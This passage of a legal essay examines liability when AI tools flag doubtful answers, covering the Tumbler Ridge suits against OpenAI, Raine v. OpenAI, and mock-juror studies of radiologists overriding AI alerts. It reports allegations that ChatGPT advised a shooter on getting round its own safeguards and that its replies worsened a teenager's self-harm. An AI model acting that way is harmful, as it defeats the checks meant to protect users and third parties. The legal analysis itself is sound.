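In the verapamil example, the vendor could display the score, decline to answer, or send the question to a pharmacist. Displaying the score is the cheapest. Declining to answer better protects people who ignore warnings, but in the tests by Obeso and colleagues it lost about half of the correct answers. A pharmacist's check would preserve those answers but would take time and money. A vendor might reasonably use a pharmacist for dangerous drug combinations and display the score for questions about vitamins.

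A warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. A company that displayed a small "low confidence" label beside instructions for a fatal dose might satisfy the duty to warn in section 2(c) and still lose a design claim under section 2(b).

The two claims may also converge. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the restatement, have proposed that claimants in warning cases should have to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning". Many claimants would find this difficult, but one whose answer had been flagged could simply propose displaying the flag.

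Lawyers in cases about dangerous conversations are already arguing that the product could have been designed differently. In a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user named Shamblin, the claimants say ChatGPT could have refused or ended conversations about self-harm and escalated cases of crisis (McGuireWoods, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependency. These are allegations, and it would take evidence to show that such features would have been reasonable and effective.

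### Could showing the flags make things worse?

Warnings are so simple to add that leaving one out can easily look negligent, but Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that too many can desensitise or confuse users. As with the law firm's alarms, that risk justifies disclosing flags selectively, but not hiding them all.

Experiments suggest that people respond when an AI system expresses doubt about a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate AI answers were, and that longer explanations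 raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

Badly calibrated scores are a more serious problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* that such scores led people to rely on AI at the wrong times, and that people had difficulty noticing the poor calibration. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then relied on the AI too little and their decisions did not improve. A vendor with poorly calibrated scores would do better to display "check this interaction" than "83% likely to be wrong".

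These were experiments with people answering test questions, so they are weak evidence about a pharmacist who sees dozens of flags a day.

People can also trust unflagged outputs too much. Suppose the law firm used to check a random half of its 10,000 citations and so caught about 100 of the 200 invented ones. After the vendor adds flags, the firm's lawyers check only the 650 flagged citations. They catch 160 invented ones if the detector has the earlier detector's 80% recall. If it is no better than chance on legal material, they catch only about 13, and displaying the flags has made the firm's work much less reliable.

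In this example, the flags help only if recall exceeds 50%. Obeso and colleagues' best probe exceeded that on long answers, but semantic entropy did not. A vendor would have a good reason not to display the flags if it had tested its detector on the customer's kind of work and found it poor. Without such a test, it would not know whether the flags would help.

### Is AI software a product in American courts?

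Claims under the restatement's product rules require a product, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals decision that held the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, and a 2023 federal decision in California that treated some design features of social media platforms as products. Also in 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms are not products, though it let negligence claims continue.

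The main decision on AI chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida held that the chatbot could be a product for design-defect claims. A trial judge made that ruling early in the case, and no appeals court reviewed it before the case settled in January 2026.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that software has features of both a product and a service, and that AI agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. If courts treated an AI tool as a service, claimants would have to rely on negligence. That might matter less in a claim about a hidden flag, because the Massachusetts court in *Lewis* judged failures to warn by whether the defendant had acted reasonably, in both negligence and warranty claims.

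The difference matters more when nobody sells or distributes the system. If a hospital builds a tool for its own staff, product liability generally doesn't apply, but the hospital still owes its patients reasonable care.

### How the parties divide the fault

A vendor and a hospital can agree in advance who will pay for an error. Gabison and Xian favour such contracts because providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their systems, but say legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable. The contract could also require the vendor to display its flags and share its test results with the hospital. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a two-lawyer firm will probably have to accept the vendor's standard ones.

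Such a contract governs the companies' obligations to each other and does not normally limit an injured patient's rights. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on how courts should divide liability for patients' injuries among developers, hospitals and clinicians.

Colorado's 2026 law replacing the state's AI Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. A court could reasonably put more of the blame on a developer that hid warnings of biased results, or on a deployer that saw them and carried on. The rule would not apply to the patient given the wrong drug advice or the client with the invented citation.

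Elsewhere, juries often decide the percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how they might do so. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how their percentages would affect the compensation and could revise them.

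About 36% of participants initially gave the AI some of the blame in at least one story. This produced 97 sets of answers that showed where that blame went. In 71 of them (73%), at least part of it went to the victim or the user.

That figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should take all of the AI's share of the blame. In a more cautious comparison, where everyone else's share is expected to grow proportionally once the AI is removed, blame moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 sets of answers (27%). The second figure is better evidence of a bias in the deployer's favour.

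One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. The deployer would then owe $30,000, which is all the victim would recover if the user had no money. If the deployer had absorbed the AI's 15%, it would have owed $55,000.

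Participants also assigned fault to victims who had ignored warnings. In a story about lost data, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants gave him 41% of the fault on average. In another, about a harmful weight-loss plan, the AI had recommended seeing a doctor, and the victim received 64%. The study had no versions without these warnings, so it doesn't measure their effect. But a vendor that displays a flag can still argue that whoever ignored it should bear more of the loss.

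That argument can defeat a claim completely in states that bar victims who were mostly at fault. In *Lewis*, the jury found the plaintiff 52% responsible for his snow-blower accident, so he recovered nothing for negligent design. The jury did award him $205,000 on a separate warranty claim.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that the victim could collect the full compensation from either of them. In the example above, the deployer would have to pay $75,000 if the user could not pay. In the experiment, jurors rarely crossed the percentage thresholds after learning about rules of this kind. They did so in 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. This counts against the possible objection that jurors would invent some fault by a rich company in order to trigger the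 rule.

The participants worked alone online and heard no lawyers or witnesses, so real juries may behave differently. The proposed rule also wouldn't restore compensation that a victim loses when assigned too much of the blame. In 23 of the 97 sets of answers, blame shifted from the AI to the victim rather than to the user.

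## Does a flagged danger oblige an AI company to warn the police or a possible victim?

American law does not generally require a company to protect strangers from its customers, even if it knows a customer is dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge victims and their families are asking a federal court in California to hold OpenAI to a higher standard, because its staff reviewed the shooter's account eight months before she attacked. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed them a duty.

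### The general rule and *Tarasoff*

Someone who hears a man in a bar threaten to kill his neighbour usually has no legal duty to alert anyone, so the neighbour's family can't sue them for staying silent. Courts make exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person, as a prison has with its prisoners, or with the victim, as a school has with its pupils.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended the exceptions to psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar briefly at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar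 killed her.

The Supreme Court of California held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have done so by their profession's standards. Depending on the facts, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

The same decision poses a serious difficulty for the Tumbler Ridge claimants, because knowing about a danger was not enough to create a duty to warn. The campus police also knew about the threat and temporarily detained Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff and owed her no such duty.

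Later law narrowed the exception. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit therapists to warn but do not require it.

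### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI accepts that its systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that it closed the account without telling the police. She then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local school, then herself. OpenAI says it did not discover the second account until after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

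The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. Another 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia followed on 21 September (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By November there were 41 suits, including one from the school district (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The victims' suits accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

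The two sides disagree about much of what happened. None of the statements in this table is a court finding.

| | What claimants allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' view | The threat was credible, and two reviewers recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | The threat did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police |
| Who decided | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers | The head of that team was not involved, and public relations played no part |
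| ChatGPT's replies | An update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content | ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times |

If the claimants can prove the allegation in the first row, they will have much better evidence than a classifier's score, because it would show that trained people read the conversations and judged the danger real. In the statement Bond quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies that the global affairs chief took part, but does not say whether the reviewers recommended a call.

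The 1,800 refusals could help OpenAI because they suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked. But if many came from the second account, the claimants can ask why they did not lead to another review. IT之家 reported that, according to OpenAI, she also complained about the newer model and said she would switch to another AI tool, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. That would weaken the claim that the update helped her, but it has little to do with the company's decision in June.

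Altman's letter of apology is not an admission that the law required the company to call the police. A British Columbia statute also stops courts from treating an apology as evidence of fault, so the letter might not help the claimants if the cases moved there.

### Adam Raine and Jane Doe

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the person in danger was the user, Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that no person intervened. The flags would be unread signals unless someone at the company saw them.

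A score of 90% here means that a message very probably concerns self-harm, not that its sender has a 90% chance of dying. Hundreds of flags on one account are far more worrying than one, but they are not independent warnings, because a teenager writing a novel about suicide could set off the classifier every evening for the same innocent reason. A person reading the conversations could probably have quickly told whether the user was writing fiction or in danger.

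OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Particle News' *openai disputes liability in teen suicide case* lists the company's defences: it had shown Raine more than 100 crisis prompts, he had misused the product, he had risk factors before he started using it, and Section 230 protected the company. The crisis prompts are a reasonable answer to a claim that OpenAI gave no warning, but a weaker one to the claim that it should have ended the conversations or involved an adult, since a hundred prompts would also show that the danger kept recurring.

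*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a difficult precedent for the parents. The Supreme Court of California held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a professional, even though they knew he had already attempted suicide. If people who offer counselling don't owe that duty, it is hard to see why a chatbot company should owe it merely because users confide in its product. But besides a failure to rescue their son, the parents allege that ChatGPT's own replies made things worse, and the ordinary duty of care covers harm that a defendant helps to cause.

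A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former partner who was stalking her. Her complaint says that OpenAI's system flagged his account and that the company suspended it, then restored it, and ignored her warnings. If she is right, her case differs from Tumbler Ridge in two ways. OpenAI would have known who was in danger, which was missing in *Thompson*. It would also have given a flagged user his access back, and courts impose liability more readily for an action than for silence. These are only allegations, and the reason for restoring the account will matter. If a reviewer had found that the flag was a false alarm, restoring access could have been reasonable.

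### The case for a duty

The Tumbler Ridge claimants mainly argue that OpenAI knew about a specific danger. In an October filing, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a responsibility similar to the one in *Tarasoff* (McIntyre describes the filing).

Specific knowledge makes the harm more foreseeable, but California courts require more than foreseeability to impose a duty to protect. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued their sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The state's Supreme Court said that a claimant must first identify a special relationship or some other recognised source of a duty to protect. Courts weigh foreseeability, blame and the burden on the defendant only after that, to decide whether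 to limit the duty. The governing body owed the athletes a duty, but the Olympic Committee did not. On this approach, even excellent evidence of what the reviewers knew would not by itself create a duty.

Courts can recognise new special relationships, though. In 2018 the same court held that universities have one with their students during classes and other activities tied to the curriculum. In that case, a student had attacked another in a chemistry laboratory after staff had learned of his delusions. The court stressed that students depend on the university and that the university controls the setting. A chatbot user may depend on the product, but the children in Tumbler Ridge had no connection with OpenAI. The claimants therefore need to establish a special relationship between the company and the shooter.

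Their next argument concerns control. OpenAI could read her messages, restrict the answers she received and close her account, but it could not stop her from opening another account or leaving her house with a gun. It has much less control than a prison, but a therapist who sees a patient once a week also has little physical control, and the court in *Tarasoff* still imposed a duty. The better objection is that a therapist has agreed to treat a particular person, whereas OpenAI offers an account to almost anyone.

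A duty may also arise from a voluntary undertaking. Someone who had no duty to help but starts providing protection can be liable for doing it carelessly. Under the Restatement, a third party who is injured as a result generally has to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty somebody else owed the victim, or that someone relied on the defendant's help.

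OpenAI runs classifiers, employs investigators and has a policy on calling the police, which looks like an undertaking. In August 2025 it said that it "may" refer imminent threats against others to law enforcement. By April 2026 it said that it does notify the police when a risk is imminent and credible. The later statement came too late to help the Tumbler Ridge claimants. The earlier one preceded the shooting, but the claimants would probably need evidence that the police, the school or somebody else had relied on it, and few people in a small Canadian town are likely to have read it.

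They could argue instead that closing the account increased the danger by moving the shooter to another account that OpenAI was not watching as closely. I would not expect that argument to succeed without evidence that the ban made her more dangerous.

The general rule does not protect a defendant whose own conduct created the risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged the dangerous driving. The Tumbler Ridge claimants could compare that contest with ChatGPT's replies. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the American magazine Mother Jones reported that the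 chatbot had advised the shooter on getting round its safeguards and had praised a weapon accessory she had made. If the logs confirm this, the claimants may find it easier to establish a duty based on what ChatGPT wrote than on what the staff failed to report.

### The case against a duty

In its motion of 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". That is plainly right as a reading of California's statute, but it does not completely answer Stacey, because judges created the *Tarasoff* rule before the legislature limited it, and they could create a similar one for AI companies. But they might hesitate to impose a wider duty on a company with no clinical training than the legislature allows for therapists.

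Even a therapist might not have been liable on these facts. The flag concerned gun violence, and the claimants say the reviewers saw a threat to "real people". Published accounts do not establish whether the June messages identified the school or anyone in it. If they did not, *Thompson* would be a strong precedent for OpenAI.

Privacy is a substantial reason against a broad duty to report. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and many would stop if they expected a police visit. In August 2025 OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. The dissent in *Tarasoff* similarly predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would be hurt. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in a 2014 study comparing American states, which estimated that mandatory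 duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One study of therapists is not enough to predict how chatbot users would behave, but it shows that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

Privacy law is less of an obstacle than the policy argument. The US Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing their users' messages, but lets them tell American authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, has found that OpenAI failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

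False alarms also become a serious problem at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a service has a billion users and that 100 of them are planning a killing. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the 100, along with about a million innocent people. Roughly one flagged user in 11,000 would be dangerous, so no sensible law would require the company to report them all.

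Suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation, clear 99.9% of the innocent users and correctly identify 72 of the 90 dangerous ones. The company would be left with 1,072 people, of whom about 7% were planning a killing. Calling the police about someone with a 7% chance of committing murder seems reasonable to me, though a visit from armed police could be frightening or dangerous for the other 93%. So the number of false alarms is a good argument against a duty to report everything a classifier flags, but a much weaker one for ignoring the few cases that trained reviewers have recommended reporting, as the claimants say OpenAI did.

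Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post, may not help OpenAI much here. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a website for models allegedly knew that two men were using it to find victims. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 did not bar a claim for failing to warn, because the claim did not depend on the owner's role as a publisher. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn. Claims about ChatGPT's replies raise a separate problem for OpenAI, because its own system wrote the replies.

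OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. That could be a serious defence to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but it is less relevant to a claim that employees should have warned someone.

### Where the Tumbler Ridge cases stand

OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that they involve British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its motion also argued that a Californian subpoena cannot reach much of the evidence on causation, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

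That point matters because the claimants must prove that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting in February 2026. They would need to show what the Canadian police would have done with the report and whether that would have kept her away from guns eight months later. The claimants reply that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. They add that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs.

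The November motion seeks dismissal of all 41 suits on several grounds, including that OpenAI had no duty to warn. The press had reported no ruling on either motion by 8 December 2026. Corley's order of 3 December dealt only with whether to seal the shooter's conversations, not with whether OpenAI should have given them to the police while the shooter was alive. Corley refused to seal the conversations as a whole, allowed narrow redactions for material such as guidance on weapons, and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

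OpenAI is also resisting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press report.

In April 2026 a federal judge in California let a suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide proceed, but did not establish a duty to warn. The decision, reported in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, depended on whether a parallel case in a state court would resolve the same claims.

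Canadian law would not clearly be more favorable to the claimants. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to attack sex workers in one part of Vancouver, even though the conversation was legally privileged. A threat to an identifiable group could justify disclosure, even without a named victim. But the court left open whether the psychiatrist had to disclose the plan.

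The House of Lords refused to impose a duty to warn in *Mitchell v. Glasgow City Council* (2009), a Scottish case that English courts follow. At a meeting, the council told a tenant who had repeatedly threatened his neighbour that he might be evicted. The council did not tell the neighbour about the meeting, and the tenant went home and killed the neighbour. The council was not liable, because it had not taken on responsibility for the neighbour's safety.

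The European Union has gone furthest by statute. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. The June 2025 flag would fit that description fairly well, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants governments to require AI companies to report violent threats instead of letting them regulate themselves.

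### What the cases mean for hospitals, law firms and banks

A hospital cannot defend itself by saying that it owes nothing to strangers when the person in danger is its own patient, and neither can a lawyer whose research tool flagged an invented citation in a client's brief. A ruling that OpenAI owed no duty will therefore give these professionals no extra protection. If OpenAI loses on duty, patients and clients will be able to cite the case as an example of a court treating a flag as a reason to act, but they will still have to prove breach and causation.

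The cases could matter more to professionals when a client threatens somebody else. Suppose a clinic in California gives its patients a chatbot to use between appointments. A patient tells it that he is going to kill his former wife, a risk classifier flags the message, and no therapist reads it. California's statute applies to threats that a patient has communicated to a psychotherapist. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeal court held that a threat passed on by the patient's father could count, but the therapist in that case had heard about it. A court would have to decide whether telling the clinic's chatbot is the same as telling the therapist. If it is not, the former wife's family might sue the clinic for leaving its alerts unread, and the clinic would reply that the legislature meant to limit this kind of claim.

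## What follows in medicine when a warning is overridden?

Mock jurors are more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a disease if an AI system had flagged it. In an experiment with 1,334 adults, the AI's alert added about 14 to 17 percentage points to the share who sided against the radiologist. In one of the experiment's two scenarios, the increase disappeared once jurors learned that half of the system's alerts were wrong. The experiment did not test an error detector that flags the AI's own answer. American rules require reports of some deaths and injuries involving medical AI, but none of the main rules requires a tool to warn a doctor when a particular answer is doubtful.

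### Two kinds of warning

If an AI system marks a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist sees nothing wrong, the alert concerns the patient and implies that the radiologist may be mistaken. The earlier drug-advice tool wrongly told a doctor that Paxlovid and verapamil do not interact. If an error detector gives that answer a high risk score, the flag instead concerns the tool's own output.

The radiologist goes wrong by rejecting the AI's alert about the patient, whereas the doctor with the drug question goes wrong by accepting an AI answer that was flagged as possibly unreliable. The doctor can also check the answer by looking up the two drugs. A radiologist who looks at the scan again may repeat the mistake, so it is harder to say what a careful response to the alert would have been.

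### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

The psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the experiment with 1,334 adults in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the details. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another of 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no.

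| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist missed a disease, the fact that an AI system had also missed it gave the radiologist little protection unless jurors also heard how rarely the system missed anything. The radiologist's position was clearly worse if the system had caught the disease. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it when they learn that it isn't.

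The 50% in the last row is the system's false discovery rate, the share of its alerts that are false alarms, so its precision is also 50%. Disclosing this rate to jurors reduced blame by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed story but by less than 6 in the cancer story. Only about 136 people read each version of the cancer story, so the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

It makes sense that the error rate helped. If half of the alerts are wrong, a good radiologist has to override many of them, so a single override is poor evidence of carelessness. But the claimant's lawyer can use the same number, because a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to study the scan closely before giving the patient a drug that makes bleeding worse. The radiologist in the story did look at the scan, so the dispute is about how carefully, which can't be determined from the AI's error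 rate.

Some medical AI would have much lower precision. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* considers a system that catches 91.2% of aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries) and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy scans. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, about 16.2% of all results would be false positives and only about 1.8% would be correct alerts, so roughly one alert in ten would be right. Bernstein's participants were not given a figure that low, but it would presumably help a radiologist more than the 50% figure did.

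The participants read short case descriptions online and did not hear witnesses or deliberate together. In every description with an alert, the alert was correct and the patient came to harm. Real radiologists override many false alarms without harming anybody, and those decisions never reach a jury.

### Reading the scan before seeing the alert

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work matters. Their second study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026 (preprinted as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, which can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

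In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI alert, and 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then again with the alert, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 participants (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 percentage points, give or take about 11. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), an article in the medical journal AJMC, points out that the 53% is also close to the 56% in the first experiment when the radiologist used no AI.

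We can't tell from the study whether jurors cared about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the alert, because the second version changed both. A hospital would want to know, since reading every scan twice costs much more than delaying the alert until the radiologist has written down a first impression.

Jurors' approval is also a poor reason to adopt a way of working that doesn't help patients. In the story, the second reading caught nothing. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone, so reading first without it might also improve care. He recommends testing this by having radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements.

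Fear of blame could also push doctors to accept alerts they believe are wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then have to go through unnecessary scans and tests. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to recommend follow-up examinations after an AI false alarm.

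A doctor who disagrees with an alert can write down why, which helps to show that the decision was a judgement and not an oversight. Clyde & Co also advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they agreed with an output. But one doctor interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting the acceptance or rejection of AI advice could affect their liability. At some institutions the AI's finding stays on the image permanently, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the alert may be the only record if the doctor writes nothing.

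### How court experts judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Doctors also override AI recommendations about treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March 2020 about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. Her doctor accepted or rejected it, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

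German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

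| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every group, participants rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among Americans in 2020, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023 the increase was only 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a successful replication, and the pattern did hold, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. The wording of the question changed slightly, so the comparison is rough. If people have become more used to AI making mistakes, doctors who disagree with it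 may now face less blame than the 2021 paper suggests.

The German physicians gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who chose the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. That is still well above the midpoint of 4, so experts with similar views might criticise the decision without calling it negligent. The physicians also rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it, which suggests that they gave the AI's advice considerable weight.

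Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians considered both the AI's advice and standard practice, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for the American adults. The interaction their model predicts was not statistically significant among the physicians (P = 0.23), so the results also fit the simpler explanation that the physicians preferred doctors who followed the AI. Each version of the story had only about 60 physicians. They came from four academic hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than real court experts.

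### When the flag concerns the AI's own answer

These experiments give only indirect evidence about error detectors. The most useful result is the 34% in the brain-bleed story, where the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors knew that only 1% of its all-clear results were wrong. A flag on that result would undermine the radiologist's defence, because the 1% is an average over flagged and unflagged results.

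Suppose the system gives 1,000 all-clear results and 10 of them are wrong. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 7 of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 correct ones. About 6.6% of the flagged results would be wrong, compared with 0.3% of the rest. A radiologist who had seen the flag could not fairly tell the jury that the risk of error was 1%.

Doctors would probably also lose some of the protection they got from following the AI's treatment advice, though nobody has tested this. Jurors may think it reasonable to trust a tool that the hospital uses routinely, but a doctor who accepts an answer marked as doubtful has ignored part of what the tool displayed. The effect might depend on the display, since missing a small coloured dot beside every third answer would be easier to excuse than missing a message that the drug combination needs checking.

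A doctor is in a better legal position if the vendor hid the warning. Clyde & Co expect a defendant to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable and so not a breach, which would leave the patient to pursue the tool's developer or supplier. That argument suits a doctor who received a plausible answer and no sign of a problem. It is less convincing if the answer contradicted common medical knowledge, and it doesn't release a hospital from a non-delegable duty.

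Doctors may need flags on an AI system's answers because they can be slow to notice that the system is wrong. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians, whatever they thought of AI in general, gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. In the aneurysm study, very experienced radiologists resisted false alarms better than inexperienced ones did. Neither study tested whether such flags would have helped.

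Jurors might shift some of the AI's share of the blame to the doctor, even if the vendor hid the flag. Participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues often shifted some of the AI's blame to users. None of the experiment's stories involved a clinician, though, so jurors may treat a doctor differently from someone using a chatbot at home.

### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

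Hospitals have used automated warnings for decades, mostly drug alerts that follow fixed rules. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These figures are old and concern simpler systems than current AI, but they show that people often override warnings that interrupt them frequently.

A high override rate does not show whether the overrides were careless. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 drug alerts at American outpatient clinics, where doctors overrode about 53% of them. Reviewers then judged a sample of the overrides against the patients' records and found that about 53% were appropriate. The results varied enormously by type of alert:

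| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

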